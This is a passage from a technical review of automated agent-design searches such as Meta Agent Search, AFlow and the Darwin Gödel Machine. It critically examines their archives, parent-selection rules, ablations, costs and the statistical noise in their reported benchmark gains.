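Zhang, Xiang and colleagues blame the weak results of Meta Agent Search on its memory. This memory is a list of whole workflows, distinguished only by order and score. As the list grows, the model has to find the useful lessons among more and more irrelevant code. *SPOGW* (2025), which describes a competing method, repeats this criticism.

The table doesn't establish that the tree caused the gap, because AFlow also had operators, examples of wrong answers, five evaluations per workflow and a limit of one change at a time. Any of these could explain the gap, and Zhang, Xiang and colleagues did not run AFlow with a flat list in place of the tree.

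The Meta Agent Search scores are also strangely low. On five of the six benchmarks they are below those of a single direct call, by 13 points on MATH and 18 on MBPP. A confusing list might stop a search from improving, but this search starts with Chain-of-Thought in its archive and returns its best scorer, so it should not end up that far below a direct call. Poor validation scores or a problem with how the agents format their answers would be a more natural explanation.

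To illustrate the problem, Zhang, Xiang and colleagues show the best workflow that Meta Agent Search found for HotpotQA. It makes 14 model calls, including two that are meant to retrieve information from a knowledge base that doesn't exist, so the model can only recall the information or make it up. The design is wasteful, but the example doesn't show that a long list caused the waste.

El and colleagues provide better support. They found that Meta Agent Search did better when the meta agent ignored its own earlier designs, which suggests that a long list of them can hurt performance. The result doesn't show that a tree is the right fix, because a search with hardly any memory would also avoid the problem.

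AFlow's records can list the same idea as both a success and a failure. In the MATH log, the model three times made what it described as the same change to the round 2 workflow, adding Ensemble to pick the most consistent of several solutions. The resulting workflows scored 52.8%, 52.4% and 47.2%, against 52.4% for the parent, so the record lists one success and two failures. The code behind the three descriptions may have differed, or the scores may have varied by chance, but the model cannot tell which from the short descriptions in the record.

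### What the search keeps and what it loses

AFlow keeps a complete archive of workflows and their scores, but a workflow can become a parent only while it is among the top three. Since scores don't change once recorded, a workflow that drops out of the top three can never return. A workflow with a mediocre score may never be eligible, even if it could lead to better ones. The only exception to the top-three rule is the blank template, which lets the search start over but not go back to a discarded idea.

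In the MATH log, round 3 produced a workflow that scored 52.8%. Three of its children, from rounds 5, 9 and 14, scored higher and pushed it out of the top three. The search never used it again, although it had been the most productive parent in the tree. None of the workflows that replaced it had a child that improved on it. Nobody knows whether further children of the round 3 workflow would have done better, because the selection rule kept the search from producing any.

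*SPOGW* also criticises AFlow for converging too early. The MATH search fits that criticism, as its best workflow came in round 5 of 20, but the best workflow on MBPP came in round 14.

AFlow also loses communication between branches. The model is given the record of only one parent, so it can't combine ideas from separate parts of the tree or learn from failures elsewhere. Meta Agent Search could combine ideas this way, and its best puzzle agent brought together three kinds of feedback. In the MATH search, AFlow's model proposed almost the same change to four different parents: solve the problem by several approaches and let Ensemble choose. It made five attempts, two of them on the same parent, so even the local record didn't always prevent repetition. None of the five beat its parent, and three scored zero, presumably because the code failed.

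### Learned operators and other successors

AFlow still depends on people to supply the operators. According to the documentation for the published *AFlow* code, users set them up by hand and add new ones for particular datasets. *A²Flow* (Zhao, Wei and colleagues, 2025) keeps AFlow's search but generates the operators automatically. A language model first turns each validation example into a small program made of separate blocks, then groups blocks that do similar things. Finally, it condenses the groups into a few general operators. It does this in six independent lines of reasoning, each with three rounds of refinement, and merges the results.

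A²Flow also gives each operator the outputs of all earlier operators in the workflow, whereas AFlow normally passes on only the most recent output. This memory lasts for a single run of the workflow and is not an archive of designs. Zhao and colleagues report average gains over the best earlier methods of 2.4% on general benchmarks and 19.3% on embodied tasks, in which an agent acts in a simulated environment, with 37% lower resource use. The larger gain on embodied tasks is plausible because AFlow's operators were made for questions and short programs. A²Flow still needs expert demonstrations to learn from, so it reduces human work but does not eliminate it.

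A search may be unnecessary in some fields. Experts in satellite image analysis, for example, already know that they must correct images before analysing them. In *Designing Domain-Specific Agents via Hierarchical Task Abstraction Mechanism*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) build agents for this work and write the order directly into the scaffold.

*OptiMAS* (Cheng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) avoids branching, on the grounds that it keeps insights from being shared between lineages. It repeatedly revises one scaffold and keeps a written list of hypotheses, each naming a change and its expected effect. Later rounds either confirm a hypothesis or refute it and undo the change. On tasks from SWE-bench Verified, with Gemini 3 Flash as the agents' model, OptiMAS solved 77.2%, the Darwin Gödel Machine 55.0% and Meta Agent Search 18.3%. The comparison does not include AFlow, and it provides little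 evidence about the effect of branching because the simple agent OptiMAS started from already solved 72.8%.

An ablation within OptiMAS is more informative about memory. Without the list of hypotheses, OptiMAS's score on the same benchmark fell from 68.9% to 53.3% with a Qwen model and from 41.7% to 22.2% with GPT-5-Nano. Both scores are lower than those of the unmodified starting agents, which solved 61.1% and 29.4%. Cheng and colleagues explain that without the list, the optimiser can't check whether its earlier changes worked.

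## The Darwin Gödel Machine: agents that rewrite their own code

In Meta Agent Search and AFlow, the program that designs new agents stays the same throughout the search, so even an excellent mathematics agent takes no part in designing the next one. In the Darwin Gödel Machine (DGM), each agent edits its own scaffold, which is possible because the agents write code and a scaffold consists of code. Zhang and colleagues released the paper in 2025 and presented it at ICLR in 2026. Zhang's co-authors include Hu, Lu and Clune, who built Meta Agent Search.

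To make a new version $c$ of an agent $p$, a search that always uses its starting agent $g_0$ as the meta agent computes $c = g_0.\mathrm{modify}(p)$. The DGM instead computes $c = p.\mathrm{modify}(p)$, so if $p$ has a better editing tool than $g_0$, it can use that tool to write $c$.

An agent's own code includes its prompts, tools and workflow. The archive and the rule for picking parents belong to a surrounding program that the agents can't change. In the code that Zhang and colleagues published, this program starts from DGM_outer.py, while the agent is in coding_agent.py and a folder of tools.

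### Does better coding mean better self-modification?

The DGM relies on the assumption that an agent that scores higher on coding tasks is also better at modifying itself. For example, the starting agent's whole-file edit tool can cause errors in coding_agent.py as it does in Django, and an agent with a better tool could avoid them in both places. Without such a link, the search could still find agents that are better at fixing bugs, but its later rounds would be no more productive than its early ones.

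The assumption holds mostly for coding. *Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up with the same first author, gives the example of an agent that gets better at writing poems without necessarily getting better at editing Python.

Even within coding, solving benchmark tasks and self-modification are different skills. Augment's *#1 open-source agent on SWE-Bench Verified by combining Claude 3.7 and O1* (2025), a blog post by a coding-assistant company, notes that SWE-bench leans heavily towards small bug fixes rather than new features. Self-modification in the DGM mostly means adding features. Wang, Piękos and colleagues (2025) also report a mismatch between an agent's benchmark score and its potential for further self-improvement.

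The link between an agent's benchmark score and how well it can modify itself is weaker still in the Polyglot experiment, where the agents solve benchmark tasks with OpenAI's o3-mini but modify themselves with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. When Zhang and colleagues ran the best scaffold from that search with Claude, it solved 33.3% of Polyglot, compared with 32.0% for the starting scaffold. The large gain with o3-mini is therefore poor evidence that the agent became better at editing its own code.

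### One iteration

In each iteration, the Darwin Gödel Machine picks a parent from the archive, which at first contains only the starting agent. A second model, OpenAI's o1, then diagnoses what the parent should improve, using the parent's code and the record of a task that the parent failed. This record includes the issue, the log of the attempt, the patch (the code changes the parent submitted), the benchmark's hidden tests and the test results.

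The Darwin Gödel Machine prompts o1 for one improvement that would help with any repository, written as a GitHub issue. The parent agent therefore gets a task like those in SWE-bench, except that the repository contains the agent's own code. It makes the change using Claude 3.5 Sonnet and its own tools. The edited copy is the child, and the parent stays in the archive unchanged.

The diagnosis prompt also contains engineering advice from the researchers, such as to keep tools from depending on a particular repository and to avoid loops that could run forever. Neither the advice nor the diagnosing model changes during the search, which Zhang, Zhao and colleagues describe as a bottleneck. An agent can get better at implementing feature requests, but it has no influence on how good the requests are. Zhang and colleagues chose o1 because it reasoned better than the other models available, and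 they see no fundamental reason why an agent couldn't diagnose itself.

Because testing is expensive, the child goes through up to three stages. It first attempts ten Django tasks, which show whether it can still edit code. If it can, it attempts 50 more, half from Django and half from the documentation tool Sphinx. It attempts another 140, for a total of 200, only if it solves more than 40% of the first 60 and ranks among the top two agents in the archive. On Polyglot, a child must solve more than 40% of the first ten tasks to reach the larger set of 50.

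A child enters the archive if its code runs and it can still edit a codebase. It doesn't need to outscore its parent, so an agent that solves 15% of tasks can enter even if its parent solves 40%. The paper describes its general approach as keeping what is "interestingly new", but the algorithm doesn't test for novelty. In the SWE-bench run, about 41 of the 80 children met both conditions.

The DGM also uses its archive differently from Meta Agent Search, which shows the model every earlier design. In the DGM, o1 and the parent work only with the parent's code and results. A child can inherit ideas from its parent, but it can get an idea from another branch only if the models generate it again. AFlow has the same limitation.

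### How the search picks a parent

The selection rule favours agents that score well and agents that have few children. If agent $i$ has solved a share $\alpha_i$ of its tasks and has $n_i$ working children, its weight is

$$w_i = \frac{1}{1+e^{-10(\alpha_i-0.5)}} \times \frac{1}{1+n_i}$$

The chance of selecting an agent is its weight divided by the sum of all weights. The rule excludes agents with a perfect score because they have no failed tasks to diagnose.

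The table shows the calculation for an archive of three agents.

| Score | Working children | Score factor | Children factor | Weight | Chance of selection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 4 | 0.500 | 0.20 | 0.100 | 41% |
| 0.3 | 0 | 0.119 | 1.00 | 0.119 | 49% |
| 0.2 | 1 | 0.047 | 0.50 | 0.024 | 10% |

The search is more likely to pick the agent that solves 30% of tasks than the one that solves 50%, because the weaker agent has no children yet. If none of the three had children, the strongest would have a 75% chance of being picked. The score factor rises more steeply than performance, although Zhang and colleagues describe selection as roughly proportional to it. An agent that scores 0.5 gets more than ten times the factor of one that scores 0.2.

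The search can immediately become more likely to build on a new child than on its parent, even if the child scores lower. Suppose an agent that scores 0.40 has its first working child, which scores 0.35. The parent's weight halves from 0.269 to 0.134, while the child's weight is 0.182.

Only working children reduce a parent's selection weight. A parent with ten broken children and no working ones still counts as unexplored, so the search can keep returning to an agent that is bad at modifying itself. This is an odd choice for a system meant to improve self-modification, but it also prevents a few unlucky failures from lowering an agent's chance of being selected again.

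### The main runs

The run on SWE-bench Verified took about two weeks and cost about $22,000. It had 80 iterations, run two at a time, and each produced one new agent. Testing 41 working agents on 60 tasks each, at $350 per agent, would cost about $14,000, so most of the money probably went on evaluation, as in Meta Agent Search.

The starting agent solved 20.0% of tasks and the best agent 50.0%. The 50.0% figure comes from the 200-task subset, which is less varied than the whole benchmark, with 153 tasks from Django, 25 from Sphinx and 22 from the astronomy library Astropy. A score of 50% on 200 tasks has a 95% margin of error of about 7 points. The best agent was also chosen by its score on these same tasks, so that score probably includes some luck. Luck can't explain a 30-point gain, but the true gain may be somewhat smaller.

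On Polyglot, the improvement was smaller on the full benchmark than on the 50 tasks used during the search. The score on those 50 tasks rose from 14.0% to 38.0%. When Zhang and colleagues tested both agents on the full benchmark, the starting agent solved 14.2% and the best agent 30.7%. The starting agent did about equally well on both sets, so the full benchmark does not seem to be harder. More likely, the search had picked the highest of many noisy scores, and part of the apparent gain disappeared with more tasks.

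Evaluating an agent on 60 Polyglot tasks cost only about $5, which made it affordable to repeat the search. Three searches on Polyglot averaged 40.7%, with a standard deviation of 2.3 points, so the search seems to produce similar gains each time, at least on this benchmark. The paper reports a single run for SWE-bench.

### What the agents changed

Six code changes led to the best SWE-bench agent:

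- **Patch check:** If a patch is empty or changes only test files, the agent tries again, up to three attempts in all.
- **Partial viewing:** The agent can open a range of lines instead of a whole file.
- **String replacement:** The agent supplies the old text and the new text, and the tool makes the change only if the old text occurs exactly once.
- **Summaries:** When the conversation no longer fits into the model's context window, another model call summarises the older messages.
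- **Several candidates:** The agent writes up to three patches and runs regression tests on each, to check that existing features still work. A further model call then compares the patches and picks one.
- **Memory of attempts:** Each new attempt receives the earlier patches and their test results. The patch with the best test score now wins, and the model call decides only between ties.

Part of the benefit of the last two changes comes from spending more. Zhang and colleagues report that the better agents cost more to run than the starting agent, although some expensive agents did worse than cheaper ones. Augment, which also used a model to choose among several patches, puts the gain from such techniques at 3% to 8%.

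The starting code made some of these discoveries easier. The description of its edit tool listed partial editing and partial viewing as unsupported, and the search added both. The code already imported a function called "score_tie_breaker" and contained a routine for running regression tests. The agent's contribution was to generate several patches and connect these parts into a workflow, but people had written the judge before the search began.

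Changes with the same purpose could have very different results. Agent 6 and agent 24, numbered by their place in the archive, both came from a request for finer editing. Agent 6 kept the old edit command, added options for changing single lines or pieces of text, and solved 23.3% of tasks. Agent 24 replaced the old command with string replacement, solved 40.5%, and became the ancestor of many later agents.

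Judging by the code, agent 6 may have done worse because of how its tool edits files. When the tool replaces a piece of text, it changes every occurrence in the file, so an edit meant for one function can alter several. It also rejects an edit that changes the first or last three lines of the file too much, which can block a legitimate change near the top. If the text to be replaced is missing or appears more than once, agent 24's tool leaves the file unchanged and returns an error that the model can act on.

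But the comparison is not a controlled test of the two editors, because agent 24 had inherited partial viewing, while agent 6 had started from the original edit tool. The scores also seem to come from different test sets, since 23.3% corresponds to 14 of 60 tasks and 40.5% to 81 of 200. Adding each editor separately to the same parent agent and testing both versions on the same tasks would show how much the editor mattered.

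The best Polyglot agent developed in a similar way. It can view part of a file, replace a string, insert text and undo an edit. It makes up to three attempts at each task, running tests after each one and passing the results to the next. Later changes let it extract more detail from the test output, such as the names of failed tests and error messages.

As with the best agent from Meta Agent Search, the winning code contains mistakes that the scores did not reveal. The SWE-bench agent's patch check recognises a test file only if its full path starts with "tests/" or "test_", or ends with "_test.py". A file called "package/tests/test_login.py" counts as source code, so a patch that changes only that file would pass the check. According to a comment in the summary function, the function leaves tool results unchanged, but the code keeps only the last two messages in full.

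A revision to the Polyglot agent's insert command introduced a flaw. The command originally put new text before the line the model specified. The revised version puts it after that line but still requires a line number of at least 1, so it can't add text above the first line of a file. The model can work around this with string replacement, which may be why the flaw survived.

### Two dips on the way to the best agent

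Two ancestors of the best SWE-bench agent, from iterations 4 and 56, scored lower than their parents, but their descendants went on to beat all earlier agents. A search that accepted only improvements would have discarded both. Sakana AI, which worked on the project, writes in its summary *The Darwin Gödel Machine* that such weaker ancestors were instrumental in finding new features.

However, the two agents may not have been weaker than their parents. On 60 tasks, a score of 30% has a standard error of about 6 points, so an agent can easily appear worse than its parent when it is just as good. If that happened here, the archive protected the search from a measurement error, whereas Lehman and Stanley's stepping stones really do score worse. An archive is useful in both cases, but distinguishing them would require repeated tests of the two agents and their parents. The dips also don't show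 that the search needed these particular agents, although the DGM did much worse in a run without the archive.

### Comparison with human-built agents

Zhang and colleagues compared their best SWE-bench agent with OpenHands, which in April 2025 was the highest-scoring open-source entry whose results the SWE-bench team had reproduced. Using the same Claude model, OpenHands solved 51.0% of the same 200 tasks, two more tasks than the DGM's agent. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the best closed-source systems scored higher.

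The DGM's agent clearly beat Aider on Polyglot, even though Aider's developers had been testing Aider on that benchmark for over a year. But the comparison allowed only one try, while Aider's leaderboard allows two.

Before the DGM experiments, Anthropic had built an agent for the same Claude model with a prompt, a shell tool and an edit tool, and it solved 49% of the full benchmark. The DGM's starting agent has the same three parts but solved 20% of tasks, and the 30-point gain brought it to about 50%. One difference between the two simple agents is that Anthropic's edit tool already used string replacement, which its engineers had found the most reliable of several methods. The prompts and test sets also differed, so the edit tool may not explain the whole gap.

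After two weeks of search, the DGM's best agent was about as good as a two-tool scaffold that people had already published, and it used up to three attempts per task. This suggests that most of the DGM's gain came from repairing a deliberately weak starting point. The experiment shows that a search can make these repairs without a person choosing them, but not that it can improve on a good human design, because it never started from one.

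The Darwin Gödel Machine's scores are now far below the best. *TestGRAD* (2026) lists a single agent that solves 79.2% of SWE-bench Verified, and newer models score higher still. Editing by string replacement is less dated. *SWE-Edit* (2026) proposes an alternative but still describes Anthropic's two-tool scaffold, which uses string replacement, as current best practice.

Most of the other features had human-built precedents too. *SWE-agent* (2024) describes a file viewer that shows a limited number of lines at a time. *Agentless* (2024) describes a system that generates many patches and chooses among them with regression tests and a majority vote. On 300 tasks from an easier version of SWE-bench, voting alone gave 77 correct fixes, adding regression tests raised this to 81, and adding tests that reproduced the reported bug raised it to 96. *Dissecting the SWE-Bench Leaderboards* (2025) finds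 majority voting in several other leaderboard entries. Augment's agent, published two months before the DGM paper, used o1 to choose among candidate patches. The request for a different approach after each attempt also resembles the Quality-Diversity agent that people had put into the first archive of Meta Agent Search.

The command names are also similar. Willison (2025), in *Anthropic API*, lists five commands in an editing tool that Anthropic released in March 2025: "view", "create", "str_replace", "insert" and "undo_edit". The best Polyglot agent's commands are these five and the original "edit". The agent's code and Anthropic's documentation for the insert command both use the parameter names "insert_line" and "new_str".

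Willison notes that the tool resembled one from an earlier Anthropic beta. Independent invention would be unlikely to produce the same set of names, so one of the models in the search may have learned the interface in training. In that case, the search selected and assembled a design that the model already knew. That is useful, but it is weak evidence that the search can invent tools that people haven't.

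## Experiments that remove or change the archive

An archive provides a backup, which is ordinary good practice in programming, so one bad change can't ruin the search. It also lets the search build on agents weaker than the current best. This second feature distinguishes archive search from repeatedly improving the best version, so experiments need to test it separately from the backup.

### Three reduced versions of the Darwin Gödel Machine

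Zhang and colleagues compared the full system with three versions that each lack one part. The starting agent scored 20.0% on SWE-bench and 14.0% on Polyglot. The last column gives the share of new agents on SWE-bench that could still edit a codebase.

| Version | Parent | Who modifies it | SWE-bench | Polyglot | Working children |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full system | Any archived agent, with better odds for high scores and few children | The parent itself | 50.0% | 38.0% | 51.3% |
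| Latest version only | The newest working agent | The parent itself | 23.0% | 14.0% | 32.5% |
| Fixed modifying agent | As in the full system | The starting agent | 39.0% | 28.0% | 32.5% |
| Always the best parent | The highest scorer so far | The parent itself | 39.7% | 30.0% | Not reported |

The "latest version only" search has no archive and scores much lower, gaining 3 points on SWE-bench and nothing on Polyglot. But it is a weak baseline, because a new agent replaces its parent whenever it can still edit code, however badly it scores. If an agent that solves 35% of tasks has a child that solves 18%, the search continues from the child and discards the parent. Saving one copy of the best agent would prevent this, so the result shows that a search needs a backup, but not that it needs a full archive. Zhang and colleagues again use a baseline without an archive in their follow-up on hyperagents.

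Always modifying the best agent so far is a fairer test of the archive. This method, called hill-climbing, keeps the best agent but never builds on a weaker one. It gained 19.7 points on SWE-bench and 16 on Polyglot, about two thirds of the full system's gains. Spreading the search over other parents can account for at most the remaining third, which is 10.3 points on SWE-bench and 8 on Polyglot.

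The version with a fixed modifying agent, which keeps the archive, did about as well as hill-climbing. On these figures, the archive and self-modification contribute similar amounts, and the full gain needs both.

Consistent with this, about 41 of the full system's 80 children could still edit code, compared with 26 of 80 in both the fixed-agent and latest-only versions. The fixed agent had to make every change with the crude whole-file editor. The latest-only search hardly improved its agents, so it may never have had a much better editor. The archive probably helped indirectly, by leading the search to agents with better tools. Zhang and colleagues report no figure for hill-climbing, so it is impossible to say whether the search needed the archive to find those agents.

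### How much of the difference could be chance

A score near 40% on 60 tasks has a standard error of about 6 points, and a score near 50% on 200 tasks has one of about 3.5. Zhang and colleagues don't state how many SWE-bench tasks they used to score the reduced versions. Scores of 23.0% and 39.0% are possible with 200 tasks but not with 60. The hill-climbing score of 39.7% isn't possible with either number, although solving 79 of 199 tasks would give it.

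If all the scores come from about 200 tasks, the full system's 10.3-point lead over hill-climbing has a standard error of about 5 points, so it is suggestive but not strong evidence that the full system is better. If the hill-climbing agent attempted only about 60 tasks, the standard error rises to 7 points. On Polyglot, the full system solved 19 of 50 tasks and hill-climbing solved 15, a lead of 8 points with a standard error of about 9. Comparing results task by task could make these estimates more precise, because the agents attempted the same tasks.

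These errors don't include the variation between searches. Zhang and colleagues report repeated searches only for the full system on Polyglot, where three searches averaged 40.7% with a standard deviation of 2.3 points. Every other figure in the table seems to come from one search.

The three repeats of the full system are the best evidence that the archive helps, better than the more prominent SWE-bench result. Hill-climbing scored 10.7 points below their average. If hill-climbing's results varied as little as the full system's, a gap this large would arise by chance about 6% of the time, allowing for the uncertainty in estimating the spread from three runs. But hill-climbing may vary more, since one unlucky choice of parent affects every later version.

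The repeats also don't measure how the agents would do on other tasks. The full system's best Polyglot agent had a smaller gain when tested on the whole benchmark, and Zhang and colleagues report no such test for the reduced versions. The full system also had more working agents to pick from. On SWE-bench, taking the highest score from 41 equally good agents instead of 26 would add about a point by luck.

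The versions appear to have had the same number of attempts, but the full run cost about $22,000 and each of the two main baselines about $10,000. Most of this difference comes from testing, because an agent that can't edit code fails early and so costs less to test. The price of one full run would have covered running either baseline twice and keeping the better result. Zhang and colleagues argue that a method that keeps improving is preferable even at a higher price, which is reasonable if the baselines had stopped improving. They don't report the cost of the hill-climbing run.

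Even if the lead over hill-climbing is real, it may not come from stepping stones. A hill climber that tests each agent only once can get stuck on a lucky score. Suppose an agent with a true success rate of 35% happens to score 42%. A child with a true rate of 38% is better but will probably score below 42%, so the search returns to the parent. The full system avoids this problem because it can still build on the child. Retesting the leader, at about $350 per test, would also avoid it without an archive of weaker agents, but none of the three reduced versions does so.

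### What the meta agent gains from reading earlier designs

El and colleagues tested whether Meta Agent Search gains anything from showing its model the whole archive. They compared three rules for what goes into the prompt:

- **All designs:** The model sees every earlier agent and its score, as in the original search. El and colleagues call this cumulative.
- **Starting designs only:** The model sees the seven hand-designed agents and none of its own. The 30 new designs are then independent attempts, and El and colleagues call the rule parallel.
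- **Best seven:** The model sees the seven highest scorers so far, whoever designed them. El and colleagues call this evolutionary.

The table gives the scores on new questions, averaged over the best agents from three runs of each version.

| Benchmark | Best starting design | All designs | Starting designs only | Best seven |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading (DROP) | 64.8 | 71.9 | 72.6 | 73.2 |
| Mathematics (MGSM) | 38.4 | 41.2 | 51.8 | 53.5 |
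| Multi-task (MMLU) | 62.8 | 66.2 | 67.8 | 65.8 |
| Science (GPQA) | 30.0 | 29.7 | 31.3 | 28.5 |
| Average | 49.0 | 52.2 | 55.9 | 55.2 |

Showing the model the whole archive gave the worst average of the three rules. Most of the gap comes from mathematics, where this rule scored 10.6 and 12.3 points below the other two. On the other three benchmarks, the differences are small compared with the variation between runs. Even the mathematics result is quite uncertain because each rule was run only three times, especially for the independent attempts, whose scores had a spread of 7.6 points.

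Comparing the last two columns shows how much the archive helps. The "best seven" rule lets the model build on its own successes, while "starting designs only" gives it no access to them. El and colleagues conclude that selecting good parents improves the search, and on the questions used during the search it did: the best 15 agents of each run averaged 53.1 with selected parents and 51.2 without. But the single best agents, which are the ones a user would deploy, scored almost the same with selected parents (60.3) as without (60.0), and on new questions the agents designed without them did slightly better.

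The long prompt seems to have led to many bad designs. In mathematics, the best 15 agents averaged 22.4% when the model saw all the earlier designs, compared with 39.8% when it saw only the starting designs. The experiment doesn't show whether the scores were lower because the prompt was long or because it contained poor examples.

An archive might still be useful if its agents had different strengths, since a system could then send each question to a suitable agent. El and colleagues tested for this by listing each agent's scores on the search questions and computing the cosine similarity between the lists. When each answer is scored as right or wrong, this is the number of questions both agents got right, divided by the geometric mean of their numbers of correct answers. The agents were often alike, and more so when the prompt contained the best seven agents than when it contained only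 the starting designs. Including the whole archive gave the lowest similarity, but El and colleagues acknowledge that this is partly an artefact, because the measure depends on accuracy. Two agents that each solve 90 of 100 questions must share at least 80, which gives a similarity of at least about 0.89, whereas two agents that each solve 20 may share none. A second measure, which counts the questions on which two agents differ, gave similar trends.

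El and colleagues also measured coverage, the share of questions that at least one of the 90 agents from the three runs solved. It averaged 95.9% for the independent attempts, 94.4% for the best seven and 94.2% for all designs. These figures are far above any single agent's score, but they overstate what a combined system could do. On a multiple-choice question, at least one of 90 agents guessing at random would almost certainly be correct, and a user would still have to know which agent to believe.

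Finally, El and colleagues asked when a search pays for itself. Suppose the search costs $C_0$, the designed agent costs $c_d$ per question and answers a share $a_d$ correctly, and the best hand-designed agent has cost $c_h$ and accuracy $a_h$. Setting their costs per correct answer equal gives the break-even number of questions:

$$n^* = \frac{C_0}{a_d\,c_h/a_h - c_d}$$

If the designed agent costs 20% more per question and gets 10% more answers right, each correct answer costs more, so the denominator is negative and the search never recovers its cost. This was the usual result, because the designed agents made more model calls. A search broke even only on reading and multi-task questions, after about 15,000 questions, and in both cases the meta agent had ignored its earlier designs. The calculation is based only on cost per correct answer, so a user who values each extra correct answer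 far more than the cost of the model calls might still prefer the expensive agent.

### Independent attempts at designing scaffolds

Gideoni, Risi and Gal (2026) made a similar comparison with newer models in *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution*. They repeatedly asked a model for a scaffold with the same prompt, without showing it any of its earlier attempts, and kept the scaffold with the best validation score. They compared this method with Meta Agent Search and ShinkaEvolve, a program search from Sakana AI that draws parents and examples from an archive. The scaffolds had to solve problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition, with at most ten calls to GPT-4.1-nano per question.

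The methods had roughly equal budgets, measured by the number of scaffolds tested, and testing accounts for most of the cost. Independent sampling tested 50 scaffolds, ShinkaEvolve about 60, and Meta Agent Search up to 90, including repeats after bug fixes. Each of these tests ran the scaffold three times on the 30 problems from the 2024 competition, and the final test used the 2025 problems.

Independent sampling did best of the three searches when Gideoni and colleagues tested the chosen scaffolds three times, but its lead over ShinkaEvolve disappeared when they tested them ten times. The estimated probability that a run of ShinkaEvolve's scaffold beats a run of the independently sampled one was 0.49. All three searches also did worse on the new problems than a hand-written scaffold that asks the model several times and takes the most common answer. Their scaffolds' accuracy fell by more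 than 10 points between validation and test, compared with about 5 for this majority vote.

Gideoni and colleagues attribute this to noisy selection. With 90 answers per scaffold, the highest score is often due to luck. They then retested the most promising fifth of the independent samples on more answers and chose among those, without changing how the model wrote the scaffolds. This produced a better scaffold than any of the original searches had, and it performed about as well as a majority vote over ten answers.

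The comparison isn't perfectly controlled, because the searches used different models to write the scaffolds. The workflows were also short enough for a model to write in one reply. By contrast, the Darwin Gödel Machine's best SWE-bench agent accumulated six changes to a larger codebase, and an independent attempt would have to make all of them at once.

Another experiment in the same paper suggests that this distinction matters. Independent sampling matched or beat AIDE, a search method built for machine learning competitions, in only two of ten competitions. A method that generates programs in batches matched or beat AIDE in six. It shows the model a few randomly chosen working programs from the previous batch. Building on earlier programs helped in these competitions, even without a permanent archive or a preference for high-scoring programs.

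### Archives in other program searches

The most thorough equal-budget tests concern programs for mathematical problems, such as packing circles into a square, rather than scaffolds. In *Automated Discovery Has No Universally Superior Harness*, Gupta, Lei and colleagues (2026) tested 30 search rules on 12 combinations of model and problem. They ran their baseline, which always builds on the best program so far, 30 or 100 times per combination and every other rule five times, using more than 3.1 million model outputs in all.

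Drawing parents from a larger pool of top scorers produced no significant gain on any combination. The most promising rule built on the best program 80% of the time and on a random program from the whole history otherwise. Its best results beat the baseline's on most combinations in 91% of simulated comparisons, but the $p$-value rose from 0.023 to 0.678 after correction for the number of rules tested. OpenEvolve's full recipe, which combines an archive with separate subpopulations and measures to keep programs diverse, came last. Hill-climbing also has an advantage on problems like circle packing that it lacks with scaffolds, because a computer can score a packing exactly and a lucky test result can't mislead the search.

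The ranking of search methods depends on the problem. In *AutoAssumption* (2026), which searches for machine learning algorithms, OpenEvolve had the highest average after ten designs, with 79.7 points, compared with 79.3 for the paper's own method and 78.5 for AIDE. Gupta and colleagues recommend starting with several search rules and dropping the weaker ones partway through. Their best such schedule averaged 85.75%, compared with 84.35% for five hill-climbing runs at the same budget.

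The ranking can also depend on the number of runs. In *Evolution or Illusion?*, Oved, Pony and colleagues (2026) ran three evolutionary searches 40 times each on five tasks. On a task about cheap data transfers, the search with the worst expected result from one run had the best expected result from 40. Single-run ablations, like most of those for the Darwin Gödel Machine, can therefore make the wrong variant look best, but they remain common. For example, *Evaluation-Free Recursive Self-Improvement for Coding Agents* (2026) ran its full system and one ablation three times each, and every other variant once.

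Agents that design other agents can get stuck. In *The Meta-Agent Challenge* (2026), the weaker agents often settled early on a minimal design and stopped developing it. An archive with a fixed selection rule is one possible remedy. Another is *AgentDiscover* (Farahbakhsh, Sela and colleagues, 2026), which keeps every attempt in a database but lets a coding agent decide what to look up and what to try next. When the agent stalls, a new session starts with an empty conversation and the same database. Such a restart raised the chance of an improvement after more than five attempts without progress.

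On a task to speed up a program, AgentDiscover got the program down to 960 processor cycles for $100. EvoX, which adapts its selection rule during the search, reached 1,098, and OpenEvolve reached 1,174. These figures come from single runs, and AgentDiscover's agent could also run its own experiments before submitting a program. Letting agents direct the search was not enough by itself to beat EvoX, since CORAL, which also does this, reached only 1,148. AgentDiscover's design still avoids the problem El and colleagues found with long prompts, because it stores everything but the model sees only what it retrieves.

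Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Mendel Gödel Machine*, argue that earlier systems use the archive only as a leaderboard for choosing parents and waste the stored records of what each agent did. Liu and colleagues' system sometimes shows an agent how an agent from another lineage handled the same task. A failure may have many possible causes in the scaffold, and comparing it with a successful attempt can rule some of them out. They prove that this makes repairs more likely to succeed, but the proof assumes that the comparisons are sound. Their simulation takes the size of the advantage as an input. With a Qwen model, the system raised the Polyglot score from 50.8% to 93.3%, but this gain includes the effects of all the system's other parts.

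The experiments therefore establish only a modest benefit of the archive, which is that a search can return to an earlier version that worked. For coding agents that modify themselves, the repeated runs on Polyglot make it plausible that building on weaker agents also helps. For short workflows, independent attempts have done about as well as archive search. No experiment has yet compared the Darwin Gödel Machine with a hill climber that retests its best agent so far, at equal cost and over several runs. Five runs of each on SWE-bench could cost $220,000 at the original prices, but the comparison would be affordable on Polyglot, where testing an agent cost about $5.

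## Choosing which earlier variant to build on

Every archive search needs a rule for picking the next parent. The rules described so far depend mainly on a variant's own score, but a good parent is one whose descendants will do well. An agent might score well because of a change that leaves little to build on, while a weaker agent might have a more reliable editing tool that makes its later modifications more likely to work.

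*From AI Assistant to AI Scientist* (2026) describes a search for training algorithms that keeps three parents in each round. In 11 of 21 rounds, the strongest later descendant came from a parent that did not have the highest score. In one round, the weakest parent, at 44.2, led to a descendant that scored 52.5, while the strongest, at 47.3, never led to anything above 48.4. Still, the top scorer had the best descendant in 10 rounds, more than the roughly 7 expected from picking a parent at random.

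*Beneath the Surface* (2026) reports a similar test with scaffolds, using the same procedure to modify every agent in four pools of four. In all four pools, the agent with the highest score was not the one whose children improved most. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because the same result would occur about a third of the time if scores and improvement were unrelated, and because a strong agent has less room to improve. A variant's score is therefore an imperfect but probably still useful guide to its value as a parent.

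### Judging a variant by its descendants

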